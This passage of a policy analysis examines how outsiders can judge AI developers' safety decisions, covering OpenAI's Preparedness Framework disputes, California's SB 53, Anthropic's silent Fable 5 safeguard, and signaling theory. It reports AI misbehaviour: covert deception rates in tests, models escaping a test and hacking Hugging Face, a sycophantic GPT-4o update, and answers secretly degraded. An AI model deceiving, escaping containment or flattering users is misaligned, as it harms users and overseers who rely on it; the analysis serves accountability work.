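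In Irregular's tests, however, the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. The model passed a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the results are weak evidence that it could run an attack reliably. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and the testers had told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo also found low but nonzero rates of covert deception.

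This evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have run an attack campaign alone, but it doesn't rule it out either. OpenAI applied two standards of proof in the same document. It switched on the hacking safeguards because it could not rule out the ability, but left the misalignment safeguards off because it did "not yet have evidence" of autonomy. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy, it would have struggled to justify leaving the misalignment safeguards off.

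OpenAI might answer that the framework classes long-range autonomy as a "research category", meaning that its threats are not yet understood well enough to set firm thresholds. That describes the science fairly, but if a required safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can measure well, the company's own opinion decides whether the requirement applies.

### What California's SB 53 adds

The dispute had legal consequences because of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, a month before the release. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the act's main duties apply to large AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (incidents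 that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), follow it, and not mislead the public about whether it has done so. Companies generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law lets the company decide most of the framework's content and change it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called this a low floor. Still, breaking a published safety promise can now be illegal even if nobody is hurt.

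The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and failing to follow one's own framework counts as a violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. Even for the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to a second California Legislature analysis, lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI could argue that its note in the system card was such a statement. But the exemption covers what a company says about its compliance, so it would not obviously excuse a failure to comply.

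There is also some doubt about which document the law applies to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate, undated document, is designated as the company's framework under the California law, and the Preparedness Framework is not. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two together describe OpenAI's practices, and that the Preparedness Framework covers cases where OpenAI goes beyond its legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* itself covers internal use only "in some cases" and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. If it was already in force in February, OpenAI might have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaking its legal duty to follow a framework, although misleading statements could still have been unlawful. Nolan's reporting for Fortune reflects the uncertainty. In February it described OpenAI's safety commitments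 as legally binding in California, and in July it described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

The document most likely to help settle the February dispute may never become public. According to the bill's digest, which CalMatters publishes, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use, and the public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

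Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can decide whether to pursue a penalty. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. That month Bonta was hiring experts for a new AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The office took public action over OpenAI's safeguards only after July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

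California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The case may therefore not settle what counts as following a framework whose wording the company itself calls ambiguous.

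### Had OpenAI's internal models reached Critical?

The Hugging Face incident started a second argument, with more at stake, over whether two OpenAI models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. In July several AI safety experts said that the models involved, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, appeared to have reached it. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

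A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out complete, "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

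Johnston thought that a plain reading of the definition covered the incident, since the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried several lines of attack and chained zero-day exploits. Calvin also thought the definition seemed to fit. But Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that Johnston saw room for doubt. The exploits may not have covered "all severity levels" if that requires the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The word "many" is also a problem for the critics, because a single incident involving two companies can hardly show what a model could do across many critical systems.

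Their case is stronger under the other half of the definition, which doesn't require many systems or every level of severity. OpenAI's framework lists attacks involving "novel zero-days" as an example of a novel cyber operation, and OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. The remaining doubt is whether the targets were "hardened", a term the framework doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that its test environment and Hugging Face's systems were not hardened enough to count, but it would then concede that it had tested dangerous models behind weak defenses. That is close to what California now alleges when it calls the environment "flawed and exploitable".

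*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the 2025 framework, described the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as "extremely high". If a threshold is too high, a company may seldom have to act on it, and if it is too vague, outsiders may be unable to show when the company should have acted.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the Critical definition. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. The statement did not name the unreleased model from the incident or explain why the attack fell short of the definition. Outsiders needed that explanation because one of OpenAI's models had just done something that closely resembled the published description.

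The incident also meant that OpenAI could not use its February defense for these newer models. They had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Even on the company's own reading, it was required to have safeguards against misalignment if it was using the models internally on a large scale. The incident shows how quickly a finding that a model lacks some ability can go out of date, though it does not prove that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

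### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI was more open about its next model, Astra. It published its precautionary finding the day after reaching it, and by September 1 it had confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI acted without waiting for critics to pressure it, even though each finding brought it closer to an expensive restriction. This is good evidence that it was honest about the test results.

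OpenAI was less clear about what Critical status required it to do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security rules. Other Astra training and testing continued under those rules, so this was a substantial slowdown but not a complete halt. OpenAI said the slowdown came at "great cost".

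Two explanations could plausibly reconcile that with the framework. The halt may apply only once a model has reached Critical, while a model forecast to reach it needs extra safeguards during development. Or OpenAI's new security rules may themselves have been the Critical standard, so work could continue once they were met. In its two August posts, OpenAI did not choose between these explanations or describe the new rules as the Critical standard. Even a reader who accepts every fact in those posts therefore cannot tell which part of the framework OpenAI believed it was following.

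In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced the rewrite on August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might already be Critical, and the old text was still in place when it reached its September conclusion.

A decision to hold a model back can be just as hard to check. In late September OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over concerns about whether it stayed within what users had authorized. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the behavior it was worried about. Barez also argued that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. The halt is reassuring about that one release, but outsiders can't infer from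 it which test result would stop the next one.

### A close call disclosed as one

Anthropic was similarly unsure about biology in June 2026. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its higher biological threshold, which covers help in designing new weapons. But it disclosed that the judgment was close and added safeguards anyway, including the near-total block on biology questions in Fable 5.

This is a better way to handle doubt than OpenAI's approach to autonomy in February, because less depends on the judgment being right. If Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, most users still could not get the dangerous help. Disclosure also gives outside experts a reason to examine the evidence. They might start with the biology tasks on which the "helpful-only" version still held back, since a small underestimate of a model's abilities could matter when it is near the threshold.

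However, extra classifiers do not stop a thief from copying the weights. A wrong judgment would therefore matter most for security against theft, where Anthropic's recommendations for the industry become much stricter above the threshold.

It is also unclear how much would have changed if Anthropic had decided the other way. The company does not commit to those industry recommendations, and admitting that a model is close to a threshold is easier when crossing it would not force a pause. Anthropic deserves credit for its candor, but the disclosure is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been under earlier versions of the policy.

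### A checklist for a disputed condition

1. Copy out the exact condition, and keep it apart from any nearby description of the risk. Mark each word that the developer has not defined, such as "hardened" or "large-scale", and check whether the decision depends on it.
2. List the evidence, and note for each item whether it could have shown that the ability was absent or merely failed to find it. Check that the developer applied the same standard of proof to every part of the condition. Where it relied on a forecast, as Anthropic did for its threshold on AI-accelerated research, ask what would show the forecast to be wrong.
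3. Find out who made the judgment, who appointed them and whether anyone outside the company saw the same evidence before the release. Ask whether any of the experts disagreed.
4. Ask what result would have changed the decision, and whether the developer wrote it down before running the tests. Then ask what the developer would have had to do differently. If the answer is very little, the finding deserves less attention than the safeguards themselves.
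5. Find the date on which the developer first published its interpretation. One that it published before it had a model to apply it to deserves the most weight. If the interpretation first appeared with the release that needed it, or after critics had complained, look for earlier documents or decisions in which the developer read the rule the same way.

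## Working out what the developer gains or loses by its choice

When a rule is vague and the tests are inconclusive, as they were for GPT-5.3-Codex, the developer must use its own judgment to decide whether to turn a safeguard on. Outsiders can't observe that judgment, but they can often work out which choice would have suited the company. The company's explanation is easier to believe if it lost something by its decision. A decision that suited the company may be just as sound, but the explanation needs more support from other evidence.

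### Listing the gains and losses

A developer chooses whether to switch a safeguard on and what to tell the public about it. An assessment should list the gains and losses from each choice separately, because a developer can gain from a safeguard and still lose by explaining it.

| | Switching it on | Switching it off | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Blocked customers may leave, though the company may be able to sell access to what it has restricted | Use rises, unless an incident drives customers away | Cautious businesses may buy, while users who dislike limits may not |
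| Launch date | Tuning takes time, but a crude safeguard can let a model launch sooner | Nothing to build or test | A published condition can hold up the next launch |
| Computing cost | Classifiers and monitors use computing power | The company saves that expense | Almost no effect |
| User complaints | False positives annoy people with harmless requests | Users complain less, and victims may complain later | Users learn why they got a refusal |
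| Liability | Helps to show that the company took care | Can look like neglect of a known danger | Admissions help people who sue, and false reassurance can be illegal |
| Reputation | The company looks careful, or overbearing | The company looks generous, or reckless | Candor earns credit but draws attention to the danger |
| Rivals' progress | Customers may move to a less strict rival, though some limits hold rivals back | The company keeps pace | A warning also tells rivals what the model can do |
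| Regulation | May satisfy a regulator or head off a new law | May provoke an investigation | Gives lawmakers evidence, which they may use against the company |

Outsiders can rarely measure every gain and loss, but it is useful just to know which effects are gains and which are losses, and public documents give some of the amounts. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of training takes roughly 20% extra computing.

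A developer's gain or loss should be measured against what it would otherwise have done, which is not always to release the model without safeguards. Fable 5's near-total block on biology questions annoyed paying users, but by Anthropic's account the alternative was a later launch, so the block also brought revenue forward. Some limits may also help a company against its competitors, as critics alleged of Fable 5's safeguard against people building rival models.

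Public warnings also have mixed effects. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while defenders fixed them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The warning did advertise a powerful model, but it also gave defenders a reason to act, and its advertising value doesn't make the flaws less real.

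The list of gains and losses should describe the company's position on the day it decided, because that position can change within months. A safeguard that only added expense in June may be the cheapest way to limit the damage after a lawsuit or government order in August.

### What an expensive choice reveals

Economists have studied when an observer can learn something about a person from a costly action that person takes. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the example of an employer who can see how much education workers have, but not whether they are worth 1 or 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so doesn't get the education. A stronger worker would spend 0.75 to earn 1 more,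 so does. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

Employers can judge workers' ability from their education only because stronger workers find education easier. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Likewise, even an expensive safeguard is evidence that a developer cares about the danger only if an indifferent developer would have found it harder to choose.

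An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Say that a developer "acts on risk" if it will switch on a safeguard because of the danger, even if doing so leaves it somewhat worse off. An outsider starts out 70% confident that a certain developer acts on risk. The developer then switches on a safeguard that leaves it worse off. The outsider thinks the chance of this was 80% if the developer acts on risk and 30% if it does not.

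Of 100 hypothetical developers in the same position, 70 act on risk. Of those 70, 56 activate the safeguard, as do 9 of the other 30. Developers that act on risk therefore account for 56 of the 65 activations, so seeing a developer activate the safeguard raises the outsider's confidence that it acts on risk from 70% to about 86%.

Suppose that the safeguard is also profitable, so that an indifferent developer would activate it with probability 0.7. Then 21 of the 30 indifferent developers activate it as well, and the outsider's confidence rises only to 56/77, or about 73%. If both probabilities were 0.8, the outsider would learn nothing and should stay at 70%.

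Leaving the safeguard off is also informative. In the costly case, 14 of the 70 developers that act on risk leave it off, as do 21 of the other 30. An outsider who sees no activation therefore becomes less confident that the developer acts on risk, going from 70% to 40%.

The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 2.7 for the costly safeguard and 1.1 for the profitable one. A developer would have to activate eight profitable safeguards, each an independent decision, to provide as much evidence as activating one costly safeguard. Readers should therefore be less impressed by a long list of safety measures on a company's website than by one measure that clearly cost the company money.

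Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the result depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 30% would end at 53% after the costly activation and 33% after the profitable one. The exercise is still useful because it makes people state how likely an indifferent company would have been to do the same thing, which is usually what they disagree about. It measures only confidence in the developer's motives, not whether the safeguard works or was needed.

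### What a developer's words and silences are worth

Talk differs from action because a developer loses nothing by saying that it takes safety seriously, whether or not it does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes messages of this kind, now known as cheap talk. It shows that a better-informed sender in effect reports only a broad range in which the truth lies, and that the messages can convey more when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

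A simple version of their model shows how quickly the developer's reports lose detail as its aims diverge from the public's. Suppose a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants to respond in proportion, the developer wants a response 0.1 weaker, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted. At best, the developer can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The public would discount any finer report, knowing that the developer would shade it downward. If the developer wants a response weaker by 0.25 or more, its reports convey nothing.

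A false statement can hurt the developer that makes it. California can penalize a large developer under SB 53 for misleading the public about its compliance, and a specific claim can embarrass a company if it turns out to be false. "This classifier was on for all API traffic from June 9" is therefore better evidence than "safety is our priority", even before anybody checks it.

A developer might be unable to lie but able to keep quiet. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case as the other main branch of the theory, and the branch's founding result is surprisingly optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says only that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said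 "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to report.

Several of the assumptions behind this fail for AI. If they held, nobody would need to force developers to disclose anything, because customers would treat silence as bad news.

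Grossman assumed that buyers could check a claim afterwards at no cost, as they can by counting apples. An outsider can't count the attacks that a monitor missed or confirm that the monitor was running inside the company. Milgrom assumed that buyers could tell when a seller was withholding information. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer ran a particular test, and a developer that expects to have to publish a bad result can avoid running the test.

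The argument also holds only if disclosure is free and the developer knows what its audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) considers firms that are unsure what their audience prefers. AI developers have several audiences, and an exact account of what triggers a classifier would reassure customers but also help attackers.

Rivals are another audience. In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger decides whether to warn the public, knowing that a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. In an invented example, a warning is worth 6 to the laboratory, and the rival responds by speeding up half the time. When that happens, a leading laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. On average, warning is then worth 4 to the leader and 5 to the other, and each warns only if the burden of preparing the report is smaller than that. The more advanced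 laboratories therefore keep quiet more often, perhaps from fear of competition, and the public still doesn't hear about the danger.

Finally, people must actually be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 422 people who played a disclosure game for 45 rounds. Senders could reveal or withhold a secret number but could not lie about it, and they earned more when receivers guessed high. Receivers guessed too high when senders withheld the number, so senders could earn more by withholding. Giving receivers general statistics about senders' behavior did not correct this. Behavior slowly approached the theory only when receivers learned the true number after every round, and users of AI products almost never get that kind of feedback about a safeguard.

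Silence is most suspicious when the developer certainly has the information and could publish it without harm. One example is OpenAI's unpublished TerminalBench score for GPT-5.3-Codex, which would hardly help an attacker. Withholding the exact wording that triggers a weapons classifier is less suspicious, because publishing it could help people evade the classifier.

### ChatGPT and people in distress

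Safeguards for distressed users can make a chatbot less pleasant to use, because it has to disagree with people, suggest breaks or send them to somebody else. OpenAI denies that this puts its interests at odds with users'. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. OpenAI also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product and may subscribe. That reasoning is fair for most users, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day, so frequent return visits can be a sign of either help or dependence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

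In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in small trials with users, even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made this worse. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout and described the launch as "the wrong call". Its account shows that by May 2 it was researching emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, but had not made this part of its pre-launch checks.

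That same April, a 16-year-old named Adam Raine died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. News of his parents' lawsuit broke in late August, and OpenAI published a long post about its safeguards soon afterward, on August 26 (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, Ars Technica). The post, *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025), shows that the company already had some safeguards. It had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and its classifiers were stricter for minors. But OpenAI admitted that this training could weaken over long conversations and that its classifiers had let through content they should have blocked. It said it had "learned over time" about the weakening, but did not say when. It had planned to write about its work after its next major update, but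 published earlier because of recent cases.

More safeguards followed quickly. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to models that reason at greater length, and promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI said that this work was already under way. The August post had raised the possibility of alerting a trusted friend or relative, but OpenAI did not start offering this until May 7, more than eight months later, when *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional version for adults.

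OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported in late October that the company's newest model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released on August 15. For other mental health emergencies, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. An automated system scored the responses against OpenAI's own standard, but clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests at the same time.

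Critics can reasonably ask why so much improvement came within weeks of a lawsuit and not before. Part of the answer may be that the work took time, since more than 170 clinicians had helped over several months. The financial cost to OpenAI also seems unlikely to have been an obstacle. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users, which is many people but a small share of the company's business. The larger commercial risk comes from false positives, which OpenAI says it must accept to catch such rare cases. But even that risk can be small. When OpenAI later gave its models short summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier conversations, it found better responses in dangerous cases and no meaningful change in users' preferences in ordinary chats.

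Age is a harder problem commercially because finding out who is under 18 means checking or estimating ages, which can put off adults and reduce the number of young users. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically set one ideal behavior for everybody, and had begun to add protections when it knew that a user was under 18. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI did not take proper steps to find out whether users were children, and that it used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one allegation than to eight independent ones.

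The safeguards of autumn 2025 are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because an indifferent company would probably have acted too under the same lawsuit and headlines. The protections it built in 2023, before that pressure, are stronger evidence. So is the quick withdrawal of the April update, though users' complaints had given the company a commercial reason to act.

### Grok's image editing

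xAI added a safeguard within a few weeks of the problem appearing. In late December 2025, people on X, the social network under the same ownership, began asking the Grok chatbot to edit photographs of real women to show them wearing bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children. The company had reason to expect trouble because Grok's image generator had offered a "spicy" setting since August, when reporters showed that it would produce nude videos of a celebrity.

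On January 9, 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, but free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's Attorney General announced one on January 14. The same day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

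The paywall should hardly raise anyone's confidence that xAI was acting on risk, because a company that cared only about revenue could easily have made the same choice. The paywall left the harmful feature available and gave people a new reason to subscribe. The British government objected that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The paywall did have a defensible purpose. X argued that it made abusers easier to hold to account, and a payment record helps identify someone. It also reduced the number of people who could make the images on X.

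The restriction of January 14 was a better safeguard, because it applied to the harmful edits themselves and limited what paying customers could do. But by then two countries had blocked the product and others were investigating it, so xAI had more to lose by keeping the feature. If xAI had imposed the same limit when it launched image editing on X, before any of this pressure, the decision would have been much stronger evidence of concern for the people in the photographs.

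### When self-interest protects the public

Commercial motives can also favor safety. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains how self-interest can make a seller trustworthy. As Rasmusen (1989) summarizes the model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers expect future prices above their costs and keep quality high so as not to lose those profits. An AI company that hopes to sell to banks and hospitals for decades has a lot to lose from one disaster. This incentive works best when customers can notice poor quality and leave, so it gives less protection to victims who aren't customers, such as a hospital that someone uses the model to attack.

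Developers can also suffer directly from an accident. In Ding's model, a laboratory's voluntary public warnings reduce the overall risk, even after accounting for rivals that speed up in response, if its only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Outside rewards can change this result, because a laboratory may then issue a warning that does more to speed up a rival than to help defenders.

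Liability pushes companies toward stronger safeguards, as the months after the Raine lawsuit suggest, but it can also make them say less. The states' complaints against OpenAI cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and a company lawyer who reads them may well advise against being so open next time. Outsiders who want candor should therefore give a company some credit for disclosing harm, even while holding it responsible for causing it.

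Employees can matter as much as lawyers. OpenAI's expert testers sensed the problem with the April update before the public did, but management gave more weight to the user trials. Afterward the company promised to block launches over such doubts even when the trials looked good. Staff concern can bring a company's choices closer to the public interest if it carries enough weight in the launch process to stop a popular product.

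A profitable safeguard may also be the right one. Anthropic may win valuable customers and please the government by reserving its strongest hacking help for vetted defenders. But opening that help to everyone would also have given it to criminals, so the restriction could be justified even if Anthropic had adopted it purely for the money.

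## Comparing a safeguard's stated purpose with its design and disclosure

A safeguard's design is further evidence of why a developer built it, since knowing what the developer gained doesn't settle the question. A company trying to prevent a danger and a company trying to hold back its rivals would make different choices about whom to restrict, whom to exempt and what to tell users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that secretly weakened some answers, and enough information is public to compare the company's stated reasons with the safeguard's design.

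### How the silent safeguard worked

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with new safeguards in four areas. In three of them, the safeguard was the visible fallback to Opus 4.8: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The fourth area, "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models), had a silent safeguard, meaning one that changes answers without telling the user. Fable 5 still answered requests that triggered it, but Anthropic made the answers less useful.

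Anthropic described the safeguard in Section 1.5 of the system card. The company soon rewrote that section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original. Anthropic said the safeguard targeted work such as building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building systems for training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. It said it could weaken answers by altering the prompt before it reached the model, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It did not say how much weaker the answers would be, and it promised that Claude would "still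 respond helpfully".

Anthropic's stated purpose was safety. It was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It was particularly concerned about helping other developers build models as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also hold back "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

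Customers who read only Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, would not have known about the silent safeguard on frontier AI development. The post listed the areas that Fable 5's classifiers covered, and frontier AI development was not among them. Anthropic also promised in the post to tell users whenever a request went to Opus 4.8. The silent safeguard did not break that promise, because it never sent requests to Opus 4.8, but a reader could easily have concluded that Fable 5 always gave notice when a safeguard affected an answer.

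### From launch to reversal

A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the passage 52 minutes after Anthropic's system card appeared there. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he believed Anthropic had never announced a silent intervention of this kind before. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

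Some of the harshest critics were people who usually take AI risk seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Ball also thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities would slow science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

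Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. It told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. On June 11 it rewrote the system card and recorded the change in the changelog.

In a longer statement, which Willison reproduced in a second post, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, which let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". The company now called this the wrong tradeoff and told users that they should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why. In its statement to WIRED, it described the purpose differently from the system card, saying the safeguards were meant to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead in advanced chips,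 for example by using Claude to optimize their own chips.

### Three explanations and the designs they predict

Anthropic's statements and its critics' accusations suggest that the company may have wanted to slow dangerous AI development, hinder competitors, launch Fable 5 sooner, or all three. An assessor can compare these explanations by predicting what a company with only one aim would have built. Writing the predictions down before studying the product helps, because people can make almost any design fit their favorite explanation afterwards.

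| | To slow dangerous development | To hinder competitors | To launch sooner | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Work that speeds up frontier models most, especially at careless developers | Work that rivals need, however careful they are | Few requests, so that a new filter disturbs few customers | Targeted certain kinds of frontier work, whoever asked |
| Visibility | The same as for other dangers, unless probing is a special problem here | Silent, so that rivals waste time on poor answers | Silent until a visible filter is ready | Launched it silently, then made it visible within days |
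| Safety researchers | Exempt, because their work reduces the danger | Not exempt if their work could help rivals | Not exempt at first, because vetting takes time | Offered no exemption in Section 1.5 |
| The company's own use | Limited too, unless the company can show that it is more careful | Unlimited | Unlimited, because staff don't depend on the public launch | Used the model extensively in its own work |

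The small scope fits all three explanations, so the 0.03% estimate reveals almost nothing about motive. The filter's boundary is more informative. Anthropic was particularly concerned about developers without good safeguards, but it filtered requests by task, and Section 1.5 did not distinguish careful customers from careless ones. A rival with excellent safeguards could therefore have received the same weakened answers as a reckless one. In Anthropic's defense, a classifier can't inspect a customer's safety practices. The company could not even check customers' nationality in real time when the US government restricted the model three days later.

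Anthropic's own use of the model fits the safety explanation only in part. The company wrote in the system card that it had used Mythos 5 "extensively in our own day-to-day work", and one of its examples was research on steering a model's behavior. This use is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow AI development as a whole. According to Fortune, Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model could not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to overtake the company that made it. Anthropic's use of the model is consistent with its narrower concern about developers with worse safeguards than its own, but any company with a good opinion of its own safeguards could make the same argument.

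Two other statements in the system card also seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Anthropic justified the safeguard by the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development", yet it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz saw a tension here in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). However, a model can accelerate development without reaching that threshold, which requires replacing large teams of top researchers or dramatically speeding them up. METR, an outside evaluator, thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

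A model can still be very useful to a rival without meeting that threshold. In Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 made training about 70 times faster on average, and Opus 4.8 made it 33 times faster. This gap probably overstates the difference in ability, because Opus 4.8 tended to stop after one round of improvements, and the older Opus 4.7 reached a 51-fold speedup. Even so, the safety concern was plausible. But since the model had not crossed the threshold, no published rule specified when Anthropic should add this safeguard or remove it.

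The lack of an exemption for safety researchers is evidence that safety was not the only motive. Anthropic was already planning vetted access for network defenders and biologists, so it understood why some people need the unrestricted model. Neither the original nor the rewritten Section 1.5 provides similar access for safety researchers, although much of their work involves training models. Anthropic may not have had time to set up vetting before a rushed launch, or it may have wanted to keep useful methods from competitors.

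The safeguard's silence is harder to explain as an attack on competitors than it first appears. Poor advice can hurt a rival more than a refusal, because a rival that is refused can switch to another company's model at once, while one that gets poor advice may waste weeks on it. But the same reasoning applies even more strongly to distillation, where poor answers would spoil the rival's training data, and Anthropic made its distillation safeguard visible. Anthropic also announced the silent safeguard in a system card that rivals were bound to read, which would have made little sense if it hoped to deceive them.

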